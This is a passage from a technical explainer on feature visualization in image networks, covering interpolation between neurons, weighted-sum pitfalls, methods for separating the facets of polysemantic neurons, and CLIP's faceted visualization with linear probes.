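The effect is strongest when both variables start close to zero. There $z^2$ is negligible, and the sum and the difference each grow by a constant percentage per step, which is three times as large for the sum. With small steps, the sum therefore grows about 27-fold in the time the difference takes to triple. From a start at (0.05, −0.04), the sum grows from 0.01 to about 0.27 while the difference grows from 0.09 to about 0.27. At that point $y$ is zero and about to turn positive. Image optimization in Lucent also starts close to zero, because the image parameters are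 initialized as noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This probably helps the shared part fix the layout before the frames diverge.

The factor of three assumes plain gradient steps. The 2017 article used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each number's steps according to its recent gradients. With Adam, a shared number doesn't automatically take larger steps when several frames push it in the same direction, so the pull toward alignment can be weaker than in the toy problem.

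### Six frames in the Lucid notebook

Lucid's interpolation notebook builds the method up in stages, using channels 476 and 460 of InceptionV1's layer 4a and images of 128 × 128 pixels. It optimizes all the frames together in one batch, and the total objective is the sum of the frames' objectives. If the frames share no parameters, batching them is only a convenience, because the gradient for one frame doesn't depend on the others.

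The notebook also includes the opposite extreme, where one full-resolution image serves as all six frames, so the frames are identical. Over the six frames, the weights $1-t$ add up to 3, and so do the weights $t$. The total objective for the image is therefore $3a + 3b$, which is 3 times the plain joint objective of the previous section.

The frames can also share low-resolution parts. An 8 × 8 grid of numbers per colour, stretched smoothly to 128 × 128 pixels, can only produce a blurry picture. The stretching also works along the row of frames. If the optimizer changes two such grids, one for each end of the row, the program interpolates the frames between them, and the row changes gradually from one blurry picture to the other. Lucent's documentation compares this kind of parameterization to a Laplacian pyramid, which describes an image as a sum of layers from coarse to fine.

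The final version adds all of these to a full-resolution part for each frame:

| Part | Grid per colour | Copies along the row | Numbers to optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique, as Fourier waves | 128 × 128 | one for each of six frames | about 295,000 |
| Shared, 1/2 resolution | 64 × 64 | one | 12,288 |
| Shared, 1/4 resolution | 32 × 32 | one | 3,072 |
| Shared, 1/8 resolution | 16 × 16 | one | 768 |
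| Shared, 1/8 resolution | 16 × 16 | two ends, interpolated | 1,536 |
| Shared, 1/16 resolution | 8 × 8 | one | 192 |
| Shared, 1/16 resolution | 8 × 8 | two ends, interpolated | 384 |

The program sums the seven parts, undoes the correlation between colours and applies the sigmoid. The shared parts hold 18,240 numbers, about 6 percent as many as the unique parts, but each one affects a large area. One number in an 8 × 8 grid controls a patch of about 16 × 16 pixels in every frame. This suits alignment because the position of an eye is coarse information, unlike the texture around it. The grids with two ends probably let broad features, such as the colour of a region, change gradually along the row while everything stays in place.

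In the resulting row, a yellow swirl in the top left corner turns into an eye. The notebook describes the alignment as imperfect but much better than in the independent frames. An earlier Lucid notebook, which reproduces results from the 2017 article, uses the same two channels and seven parts. Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, so anyone starting now would more likely use Lucent, which offers the same interpolation objective in PyTorch.

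### The optional alignment objective

Shared parts leave each frame's objective alone. The Lucid notebook also shows an add-on that changes it. The extra term, called the alignment objective, penalizes differences between the activations of nearby frames in layers 3b and 4a. Written out with the notebook's settings, the total is

$$J = \sum_i J_i(x_i) \;-\; 0.1 \sum_{\ell \in \{3b,\,4a\}} \; \sum_{i<j} \frac{D_\ell(x_i, x_j)}{5^{\,j-i}}$$

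where $D_\ell(x_i, x_j)$ measures how far apart frames $i$ and $j$ are in the activations of layer $\ell$, compared position by position. The penalty falls by a factor of 5 with every further step between two frames, so frames three steps apart count 1/25 as much as direct neighbours.

Because the activations of one frame now enter the penalty for the others, a frame is no longer the best image for its own mixture of the two neurons. The notebook acknowledges this and presents the term as mostly an aesthetic experiment. In this example, the penalty also discourages the change in activations that the interpolation is meant to produce, because channels 476 and 460 are themselves part of layer 4a. They are only two of the layer's roughly 500 channels and the penalty's weight is small, but it most affects the frames on either side of any sharp change.

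This matters for reading the published pictures because both articles used such a term. The interpolations in *Feature Visualization* use a small alignment objective as well as shared parts, and the objective for the final result in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* penalizes differences between adjacent frames. However, according to Lucent's documentation, shared parts work quite well by themselves and the alignment objective "may just be obsolete".

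### The middle of the row is not the middle of the mixture

A viewer naturally reads the frame at $t = 0.5$ as half one neuron and half the other. The two toy pairs from the previous section show why this is unsafe. In the linear pair, $a = 10x_1$ and $b = 2x_2$, with the image $(x_1, x_2)$ on the circle of radius 1. The objective at $t$ is then $10(1-t)x_1 + 2t\,x_2$, and the best image points in the direction $(10(1-t),\ 2t)$. Both neurons reach the same fraction of their maximums when these two numbers are equal:

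$$10(1-t) = 2t \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \tfrac{10}{12} \approx 0.83$$

In the squared pair, $a = 10x_1^2$ and $b = 9x_2^2$, and the objective equals $9t + (10 - 19t)\,x_1^2$. As long as $10 - 19t$ is positive, the best image has $x_1^2 = 1$ and shows only $a$. It switches abruptly to showing only $b$ when $t$ passes $10/19 \approx 0.53$ and the coefficient becomes negative.

For a row of six frames, the fractions of their maximums that $a$ and $b$ reach are as follows.

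| $t$ | Linear pair | Linear pair, each response divided by its maximum | Squared pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 0.2 | 100%, 5% | 97%, 24% | 100%, 0% |
| 0.4 | 99%, 13% | 83%, 55% | 100%, 0% |
| 0.6 | 96%, 29% | 55%, 83% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.8 | 78%, 62% | 24%, 97% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

In the linear pair, the first four frames show almost only $a$'s pattern, and most of the change happens in the last two steps. This is because $a$ has the larger scale, but a viewer might conclude that $a$'s pattern is more robust than $b$'s. Dividing each response by its maximum removes this distortion. In the squared pair, the division only moves the jump from 0.53 to 0.5.

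In both pairs, the critical value of $t$ is $A/(A+B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two neurons' maximums. Channels 476 and 460 have solo scores of 1281 and 1673 in the interpolation notebook, so their critical value would be about 0.43, and scale alone should not distort that example badly.

These difficulties are familiar in multi-objective optimization, which studies problems where one goal can only improve at the expense of another. The set of best compromises is called the Pareto front, and for two neurons it is the curve of achievable pairs $(a, b)$ from the previous section. Das and Dennis (1997) examined the weaknesses of weighted sums in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, twenty years before the first neuron interpolations. A pair of weights determines the slope of the front at the chosen point, but not how far along the front that point lies.

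*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) traces the uneven spacing to this in structural design, where an optimizer decides where to put material. Evenly spaced weights produced solutions that crowded together on some stretches of the front and lay far apart on others, because the slope changes quickly where the front bends sharply. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019), which weighs the reliability of ceramic components against their cost, makes the same general point about evenly spaced weights but considers the method usually good enough for a rough approximation of the front.

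The jump in the squared pair is also a known case. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example of a straight front, where a weighted sum reaches the points in between only at one exceptional weight, which selects all of them at once. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) covers the sagging front, where a weighted sum finds only the two extremes. It warns against weighted sums when the shape of the front is unknown, as it normally is for two neurons.

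Other objectives can reach the middle of such a front. One that *Trade-off invariance* recommends for fronts of any shape is the weighted Chebyshev objective, which minimizes the larger of two weighted shortfalls. For the squared pair, with each response divided by its maximum, a frame would minimize the larger of

$$(1-t)\Big(1 - \frac{a}{10}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad t\Big(1 - \frac{b}{9}\Big)$$

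The two are equal when $a$ reaches the fraction $1-t$ of its maximum and $b$ reaches the fraction $t$. In the frame at $t = 0.4$, $a$ is then at 60 percent of its maximum and $b$ at 40 percent, and the row changes evenly. The interpolation objective in Lucid and Lucent is the plain weighted sum.

### Where a smooth row can get its smoothness

The plain weighted sum is far from guaranteed to produce a well-behaved row, and some of the smoothness in a published row may come from the procedure. The clearest case is the placement of shapes. The shared grids push all six frames toward one layout whatever the two channels respond to, so any two patterns that fit in a patch of similar size could turn into each other. A swirl that becomes an eye in the same spot of a later frame is therefore not good evidence that the network treats swirls and eyes as variants of one thing.

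The alignment objective can go further and create mixtures that neither neuron's objective favours. Take six frames of the squared pair, and let the fraction of $a$'s maximum in each frame be $f_i$, so that $b$ reaches $1 - f_i$ of its own. Without a penalty, the fractions along the row are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Now subtract $5(f_i - f_{i+1})^2$ from the total for each pair of neighbours. The best row becomes

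$$1,\quad 1,\quad 0.78,\quad 0.32,\quad 0,\quad 0$$

and the jump has turned into a fade. The responses of the two neurons are the same functions of the image as before. Only the penalty has changed, and a viewer who saw the second row would wrongly conclude that the two features blend.

Stopping early has the same effect, even with no penalty and no shared parts. In the squared pair, the optimizer's speed is proportional to $10 - 19t$, which is 10 in the first frame, 2.4 in the third and −1.4 in the fourth, where the negative sign means movement toward $b$. If every frame starts from the halfway image and follows plain gradient steps, and the run stops when the first frame has reached 99 percent of $a$'s maximum, the fractions of $a$ along the row are 99, 95, 75, 34, 8 and 2 percent. This looks like a gradual transition, but a longer run would turn it back into a jump. The Lucid notebook's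 default is 512 steps, while the images at the top of the notebook took 2560, so rows from the two settings may differ in how gradual the transition looks as well as in image quality.

Smoothness can also hide a change that depends on where the optimizer started. On a sagging front, the pictures of $a$ alone and of $b$ alone can both be peaks of the same frame's objective, and the frame reaches one or the other depending on which basin of attraction it starts in. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* describes this as a lack of control over which local part of the front a given weight leads to. Shared parts alter the basins by design, so they can keep a frame on its neighbours' peak and shift the place in the row where $a$ gives way to $b$.

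A few checks separate these causes. Running the optimization for several times as many steps shows whether the middle frames are still moving toward one end. Removing the alignment objective shows whether it holds them in the middle. The most direct check is to measure both neurons' responses in each finished frame and divide each response by that neuron's solo maximum. Plotting the six pairs of values shows how the frames are spaced, which can't be read from $t$.

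## Separating the different things one neuron responds to

Optimizing an image for a single neuron can run into the same trouble as optimizing it for two. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that when a neuron has several facets, feature visualization often draws them all at once, which makes the picture nonsensical, or shows only one of them. For example, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 network responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and its optimized picture contains pieces of both.

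The link to joint optimization is direct. Suppose two detectors in the layer below, with responses $u(x)$ and $v(x)$, feed a neuron through positive weights. Leaving out a constant, the active neuron's response is

$$a(x) = w_u\,u(x) + w_v\,v(x)$$

This is the weighted joint objective from the previous sections, with weights set by training, so the picture should blend the two facets if they fit on the same pixels and drop one if they don't.

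### Mutual inhibition

The CLIP study adds a possible reason why some pictures show every facet and others only one. The detectors for different facets may inhibit each other, so a strong response in one lowers the response of the other. The study's example is a circuit in InceptionV1 that recognises dog heads in any pose, which Olah and colleagues traced through the weights. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other at every step. The circuit ends in neurons that respond to both pathways, and so to a head facing either way.

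A toy version shows how the strength of the inhibition matters. Let $L$ and $R$, each between 0 and 1, measure how much of a left-facing and a right-facing head an image contains. The two detectors and the final neuron are

$$l = \max(0,\ L - cR), \qquad r = \max(0,\ R - cL), \qquad a = l + r$$

where $c$ is the strength of the inhibition. An image with one complete head scores 1. An image with both complete heads scores $2(1-c)$. If $c$ is below 0.5, the best picture contains both heads, and if $c$ is above 0.5, it contains only one.

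With strong inhibition, the starting noise determines which head remains. If $c = 0.9$ and the image starts at $L = 0.5$, $R = 0.4$, the left-facing detector responds at 0.14 and the right-facing detector is at zero, because 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 is negative. The total is then $L - 0.9R$, so the optimizer strengthens the left-facing head and erases the other one. Starting at (0.4, 0.5) ends with the right-facing head instead. Both heads remain only if they start almost equally strong.

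The CLIP study presents mutual inhibition only as a belief, and the dog-head neuron is an awkward example of it. Olah and colleagues describe the geometry of the neuron's optimized picture as impossible, so the inhibition did not reduce the picture to one clean pose. They also found more direct connections that carry parts of a head to the later neurons without passing through the left and right pathways, which would make the inhibition weaker overall. They plan to edit the circuit's weights, which would be a more direct test than looking at pictures.

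Ordinary feature visualization is also poorly suited to studying inhibition, because a picture that maximizes a response leaves out whatever would lower it. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) proposed studying "maximally tense images", which excite and inhibit the same feature at once.

### Starting from an average photograph

If the starting point determines the facet, a researcher can choose the facet by choosing the starting point. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) did this for the output neuron of each class in CaffeNet.

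1. Run the roughly 1300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the activations of fc7, the last layer before the output. This gives 4096 numbers per photograph.
2. Reduce the 4096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most. Then reduce the 50 to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
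3. Divide the map into 10 groups with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. In each group, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre into one blurry image.
5. Start the usual optimization from that image instead of from noise.

All ten runs have the same objective. For the "grocery store" neuron, they produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the store seen from the car park. For the "bow tie" neuron, they produced a bow tie on a white background, people wearing one, and cats wearing one. Some of the grocery pictures were so specific that the network classified them first as "custard apple" or "fig" and second as "grocery store".

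The method seems to do more than sharpen the average photograph it starts from, which supplies colours and a rough layout. The optimized images often departed from the outlines in the average and showed the object at a different scale. The method also failed to reproduce some starting images, producing whole peppers from photographs of stuffed or cut-open ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have linked stuffing to the class, or that whole peppers are so common that their basin of attraction is much larger.

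They also started runs from blends of two photographs from different groups, with eight intermediate blends per pair. The runs usually produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. For example, the "ostrich" runs ended with either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. The toy model predicts this when inhibition is strong, although facets that only compete for the same pixels would behave the same way.

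Hidden neurons have no class to draw photographs from, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1000 images or image patches, out of 50,000, that excited each neuron most. The first two layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for a neuron differed, at first in rotation and colour and in later layers in the kind of object. One neuron in layer fc6 gave a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top images also included whales and sharks, so it may detect something like "underwater", or the groups may have been too coarse to separate the animals. Two methods for tracing the response back to the pixels did not show which explanation was right.

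The method can miss facets or show facets that don't exist. For one hidden neuron, optimization converged on a yellow dog both when it started from a white photocopier and when it started from a truck. Conversely, k-means returns ten groups even if the neuron responds to all the photographs in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues left open how to choose the number of facets automatically. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later judged that the approach had limited success.

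### Rewarding pictures for being different

Their own remedy in *Feature Visualization* needs no photographs. It optimizes several pictures of the same neuron together and adds a diversity term, which rewards the pictures for differing from each other. The comparison uses the Gram matrix, which researchers in style transfer (repainting one image in the style of another) use to describe style. For a layer whose channel $i$ responds with $h_i(p)$ at position $p$, the matrix has the entries

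$$G_{i,j} = \sum_p h_i(p)\,h_j(p)$$

An entry is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Let $g_m$ be the matrix of picture $m$, written out as one long list of numbers. The diversity term adds up the cosine similarities between the lists of different pictures and puts a minus sign in front:

$$D = -\sum_{m \neq n} \frac{g_m \cdot g_n}{|g_m|\,|g_n|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 for two lists in the same proportions and 0 for two that have nothing in common.

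For example, a layer might have two channels and two positions. In picture A, channel 1 responds with 1 on the left and channel 2 with 1 on the right, so the matrix entries are (1, 0, 0, 1). Picture B swaps the two sides and has the same entries, so its similarity to A is 1 and the term does not reward the swap. In picture C, both channels respond with 1 on the left, so the entries are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the similarity to A is 0.71. The term therefore rewards a new combination of features but not a new layout. The alignment objective for interpolated frames compares activations position by position and penalizes differences, so it discourages a new layout.

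With this term, the pictures for channel 4a:97 of InceptionV1 show four different curvy patterns, and those for channel 5a:9 show several kinds of balls. The ordinary picture for channel 4a:143 shows eyes and downward curves, which wrongly suggests that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures have no eyes, and one has upward curves, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that excite it support this, since they include a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

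The article also reports that the pressure to differ can produce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes, and make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. In the ball example, one would like the pictures to separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls, but they don't. The pressure also applies to neurons with only one facet, so varied pictures alone don't prove that a neuron has several. The pictures need to be checked against photographs, as for 4a:143.

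### Cat or car

The same technique produces pictures of cats, foxes and cars when applied to the polysemantic channel 4e:55. These pictures were part of the argument that the channel's facets are unrelated.

The CLIP study concluded that the neuron computes "OR(cat, car)", because the pictures show a coherent cat head, whiskers included, and the chrome and corners of a car. If the neuron instead detected one simple feature that cats and cars share, adding a cat's other features to a picture would not activate it more. The network might, for example, represent cat eyes and car headlights similarly, and then a picture would need only that shared feature.

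The argument is convincing for whole objects but weaker for any single detail, because the diversity term can add details of its own. The neuron could also respond to a feature the two objects share, in addition to their separate features, and a picture with whiskers would not rule that out.

Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret, as well as their own visualizations. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each. The obvious place to look for a way to separate the meanings is the layer below, because cats and cars presumably activate the neuron through different inputs.

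### Sorting photographs by what feeds the neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, sort a neuron's top photographs by those inputs. For neuron $k$ with response $a_k$, they compute how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The CLIP study had used the same product of activation and gradient three years earlier, when it replaced the plain activations in the diversity term and reported dramatically better pictures. (Its facet term, which steers a picture toward a chosen theme, uses the product as well.)

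The product helps because activations also record things that the neuron ignores. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on whiskers, 2 on chrome and 0 on sky. Three photographs excite it equally:

| Photograph | Activations (whiskers, chrome, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Car outdoors | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 6, 0) |
| Cat indoors | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |

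The outdoor cat's activations are closer to the car's (distance 4.2) than to the indoor cat's (5), so a clustering algorithm would group the outdoor cat with the car because both photographs contain sky. The two cats have identical contributions, and the car's are 8.5 away.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 photographs that activate it most and used k-means to divide the photographs' contribution lists into two groups. They treated each group's centre as a "virtual" neuron and assigned each new image to the nearer centre. One neuron's photographs split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into printed letters and orcas.

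To measure the quality of the groups, the researchers cropped each photograph to the part that mattered to the neuron and compared the crops by their CLIP codes. PURE's groups were more distinct than those from an earlier method that clusters activations, and almost as distinct as groups made from the crops with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Both results also held when the researchers divided the photographs into three, four or five groups.

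The tests also give an idea of how common the problem is. In ResNet-50, dividing the photographs in two made a clearly larger difference for a few hundred of the layer's 2048 neurons than for the rest. Using more groups often brought the groups closer together, which suggests that most neurons respond to roughly one thing. But CLIP is an imperfect measure of this. It treats toy windmills and dogs' ears as different things, for example, but neuron 271 probably responds to a single feature, the triangular shapes found in both.

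Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, arrived at nearly the same quantity for language models. A neuron embedding is the list of a neuron's inputs, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{w}$$

When a ReLU neuron is active, its gradient with respect to each input is the weight on that input, so $\mathbf{e}$ equals PURE's $R$.

Foote tested the idea on GPT2-small, using for each neuron up to 100 text examples that activated it to at least 75 percent of its maximum. The clustering merges examples until the groups are more than a set distance apart, so the number of groups can differ between neurons. Compared with clustering the unweighted inputs, the median distance within groups fell from 0.31 to 0.21 and the median distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The distances for the two methods are measured in different spaces,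 so tighter groups need not be more meaningful. Foote's evidence that the groups contain fewer errors is anecdotal.

One neuron in GPT2-small had a rare second behaviour, and examples of its main behaviour outnumbered examples of the second by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read only the top few examples would think such a neuron had a single behaviour. If an image neuron had a facet this rare in the dataset, the ratio would not limit what an optimized picture could show, but it would limit the photographs people use to check the picture.

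### Splits that an optimizer can use

PURE sorts photographs without changing the network, so there is no separate unit whose response an optimizer could maximize. Hesse and colleagues therefore split the channel itself. They first look for a channel that matters to two classes and compare the average contributions it receives from the layer below for each class. If the cosine similarity is under 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic. The similarity was 0.47 for channel 1660, which matters to clocks and cauliflowers.

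They then replace the channel with three. Suppose its weights are 2 on clock digits, 2 on cauliflower florets and 1 on sharp edges, which both objects have. The first new channel has weights (2, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 2, 1). Their sum counts the edges twice, so subtracting a third channel with weights (0, 0, 1) gives exactly the original channel.

Optimized pictures of the two new channels show clocks and cauliflowers mostly apart, though faint cauliflower patterns remain in the clock picture. Hesse and colleagues suspect that these come from the shared weights, which would play the role of the edges in the example. Averaged across all the channels they split, the new channels' activations were 114 and 125 percent of the original on images of their own class, and −9 and −21 percent on images of the other class. The method needs class labels, and they tried it only on pairs of concepts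 in the second-to-last layer. *VITAL* (2025), a newer visualization method, also shows single pictures of polysemantic neurons alongside separate pictures of the concepts they respond to.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels and for the third channel. It groups the normalized contribution lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, works out their number from the data and leaves out doubtful points. A weight that clearly belongs to one group goes to that group's subunit, and the subunits share the other weights equally. In the example above, the subunits would get (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5), which add up to the original weights.

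The split loses nothing, so DINOv2 kept its 84.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while most of the sparse autoencoders in the comparison lost between one and seven points. A score for how similar each unit's top images are rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 after the split. The best sparse autoencoder scored 56.9. Three vision-language models ranked DUNE second, behind an older matrix factorization method that lowered accuracy by six points.

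Bağcı and colleagues split each neuron independently, so subunits of different neurons may detect the same thing. The subunits also respond weakly to many images, sometimes with negative values, which makes them less tidy than the features of a sparse autoencoder. The published examples, such as those for a unit that splits into four, are photographs. But each subunit has its own weights, so an optimizer could generate an image for each one.

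Counting the facets still depends on someone's judgement of what belongs together, and researchers have begun to use other models to make that judgement. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 looks at a neuron's top 20 images, with maps of where the neuron fired, and decides whether one visual feature explains them all. The prompt allows for textures and other patterns without a ready name, which should help with cases like the triangles. But 20 images can easily miss a rare facet. If one facet outnumbers another 50 to 1 among a neuron's strongest images, a random 20 of them would include the rare one only about a third of the time.

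## Steering a neuron's picture toward faces, text or scenes

Clustering and diversity terms leave the choice of facets to the data or to chance, so researchers have to identify the facets afterwards. With CLIP, researchers often know beforehand which facets to look for, because many of its neurons respond to faces, text and scenes that share one idea. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* therefore introduced faceted feature visualization. A researcher supplies images of a theme, and the optimizer produces a visualization of the neuron that fits the theme. Gabriel Goh, who led the study, developed the method from the diversity term.

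### Training a probe for the theme

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect images of the theme, such as photographs of faces, and a second set of ordinary natural images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in a layer below the neuron.
3. Train a linear probe on these activations to tell the two sets apart, and keep its weights $w$.
4. Optimize an image for the neuron as usual, with an extra term in the objective that uses $w$.

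The probe has one weight for each activation $g_i$ in the layer. It adds up the weighted activations and a constant $b$, and the sigmoid function turns the total into the probability that the image shows the theme:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot g + b)$$

Training changes only $w$ and $b$. In logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, each theme image changes $w$ in proportion to $(1-p)\,g$ and each ordinary image in proportion to $-p\,g$.

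Suppose the layer has three units, which respond to smile-shaped curves, letter strokes and hair. Their average activations are (1.5, 1, 4) on the face photographs and (1, 2, 1) on the ordinary images. If the weights start at zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every image, so the first round of training moves $w$ in the direction of the difference between the averages, (0.5, −1, 3). The hair unit gets the largest weight because it separates the two sets best.

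A probe weight therefore depends on both sets of images. If the ordinary images had been photographs of dogs, the hair unit would have been active in both sets and would have had a much smaller weight, even with the same face photographs.

### Which photographs define each facet

The CLIP study names the image collections for five of its facets:

| Facet | Source of the theme images |
|---|---|
| Face | a mixture of FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ |
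| Architecture | SUN397 |
| Indoor scenes | SUN397 |
| Nature | SUN397 |
| Pose | bounding boxes from VOC2012 |
| Text | not named |
| Logo | not named |

SUN397 is a collection of photographs of places, sorted into 397 kinds of scene. VOC2012 comes from an object recognition contest, and its bounding boxes are rectangles around the objects in each photograph. The boxes for the pose facet presumably enclose people. FairFace contains faces balanced by race, gender and age. Flickr-Faces-HQ contains the photographs that Karras, Laine and Aila used in 2019 to train an image generator. Mixing two collections of faces probably helps, since a probe trained on only one could learn that collection's cropping or lighting.

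The study doesn't name the ordinary images either, and it describes the layer used to train the probes only as one of the lower layers. Anyone repeating the text and logo facets has to choose the images for both sides of the comparison, and the dog example shows that both sides affect the weights.

In its announcement of the study, OpenAI showed neurons under seven headings: any, text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature. "Any" is presumably the ordinary picture without a theme. The study's overview of neuron families shows one picture per neuron, either ordinary or faceted, and the researchers picked whichever illustrated the neuron best. They labeled each neuron after looking at hundreds of images and words that activate it, so the labels aren't based on the faceted pictures alone.

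### The objective

The method splits the network at the probe's layer. The function $g$ takes the image $x$ to the list of activations in that layer, and $f$ takes those activations through the remaining layers to the neuron's response. The ordinary objective $a(x)$ is then $f(g(x))$. The faceted objective is

$$J(x) = f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ has one entry for each unit in the probe's layer, giving the rate at which the neuron's response would change if that unit's activation rose slightly. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so $g \odot \nabla f$ is the list of contributions that PURE later used to sort photographs. Applying $w^{\top}$ multiplies each contribution by its probe weight and adds up the results.

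The neuron and the probe must be in different layers. If they shared a layer, the gradient would be 1 for the neuron itself and 0 for every other unit, so the objective would reduce to $(1+w_k)\,g_k$. This only rescales the plain objective, so the theme would not change which image is best as long as $w_k$ is above −1. A probe on the pixels themselves would also do badly, because a weighted sum of pixels is a poor detector of faces. The probe needs a layer whose units already detect parts of the theme, such as eyes or letters, with enough separate units still feeding the neuron.

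### Why the probe is not simply added

The obvious way to steer a picture is to add the probe's score:

$$J_{\text{simple}}(x) = f(g(x)) + w^{\top}g(x)$$

This is the joint objective for two neurons, with the probe acting as the second neuron, so the theme can dominate the picture or appear separately in a corner. The CLIP study found that the version with the gradient gave far better pictures. It suggests that $\nabla f$ acts as a filter, reducing the weight of activations the neuron doesn't depend on.

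The filter is easy to see when $f$ is linear, which is the only case in which the following formulas are exact. If the neuron reads the units with weights $v_i$, then $f(g) = \sum_i v_i g_i$ and the gradient is simply $v$. The faceted objective becomes

$$J = \sum_i v_i g_i + \sum_i w_i\,g_i\,v_i = \sum_i v_i(1+w_i)\,g_i$$

while the simple version gives $\sum_i (v_i + w_i)\,g_i$. In the simple version, the probe adds its own weight to each unit. In the faceted version, it multiplies the weight that the neuron already has, and a unit with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the probe's weight is.

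Suppose a neuron for happiness takes input from the three units in the probe example, with weights $v = (2, 1, 0)$. Smile-shaped curves excite it most, the letters of words such as "joy" excite it somewhat, and hair has no effect. The face probe has weights $w = (0.5, -1, 3)$. As in the earlier toy cases, the activations have a fixed length, $g_1^2 + g_2^2 + g_3^2 = 1$.

| Objective | Weights on smile, letters, hair | Best activations | Neuron's response |
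|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (2, 1, 0) | (0.89, 0.45, 0) | 2.24 |
| Simple | (2.5, 0, 3) | (0.64, 0, 0.77) | 1.28 |
| Faceted | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 |

Both steered versions remove the letters, as intended. But the simple version also fills the picture with hair, which does not activate the neuron, and the neuron's response falls by 43 percent. The faceted version leaves only the smile, and the response falls by 11 percent.

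The same filter probably explains why the product also improved the diversity term, which no longer rewards differences in units that the neuron ignores.

The CLIP study published no measurements comparing the two objectives. Some support has since come from *VITAL*, which also multiplies activations by a measure of their relevance to the neuron. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the neuron's response backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. In one of its examples, a neuron detects a bird's beak. Grass is common in photographs of birds, so features that respond to grass are often active at the same time, and without the relevance scores grass can end up in the picture.

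Relevance scores can also remove parts that a person would look for. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, *VITAL* with relevance scores produced a picture of only the cap and the colour of the spores, without the stem. This is probably closer to what the network uses.

### Where the signs go wrong

The factor $1 + w_i$ is negative when a probe weight is below −1. For a unit that excites the neuron, this is just strong steering, because the objective then discourages something outside the theme. For a unit that inhibits the neuron, two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the objective encourages that unit.

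The happiness neuron might also have inhibitory connections from units for frowns and storm clouds, both with $v = -1$. Frowns are common in photographs of faces and storm clouds are rare, so we can give them probe weights of 3 and −3, respectively. The table compares these with two excitatory units that have the same probe weights.

| Unit | $v$ | $w$ | Simple: $v + w$ | Faceted: $v(1+w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
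| Smiling eyes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Party balloons | 1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Frowns | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Storm clouds | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |

The simple version rewards frowns because they belong to faces, even though they lower the neuron's response. The faceted version correctly suppresses frowns, but it rewards storm clouds, which also lower the neuron's response and don't belong to faces. Each unit of cloud activation contributes −1 to the neuron. Multiplying this by the probe's weight of −3 gives a reward of 3, which outweighs the loss of 1.

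How often this happens depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the activations. If every activation in the probe's layer were ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network would produce the same outputs. A probe trained on the larger activations would need weights only a tenth as large. For the happiness neuron, the probe's weights would be (0.05, −0.1, 0.3), and on the original scale the faceted objective would have weights of (2.1, 0.9, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0). No sign could flip, but the theme would hardly affect the picture.

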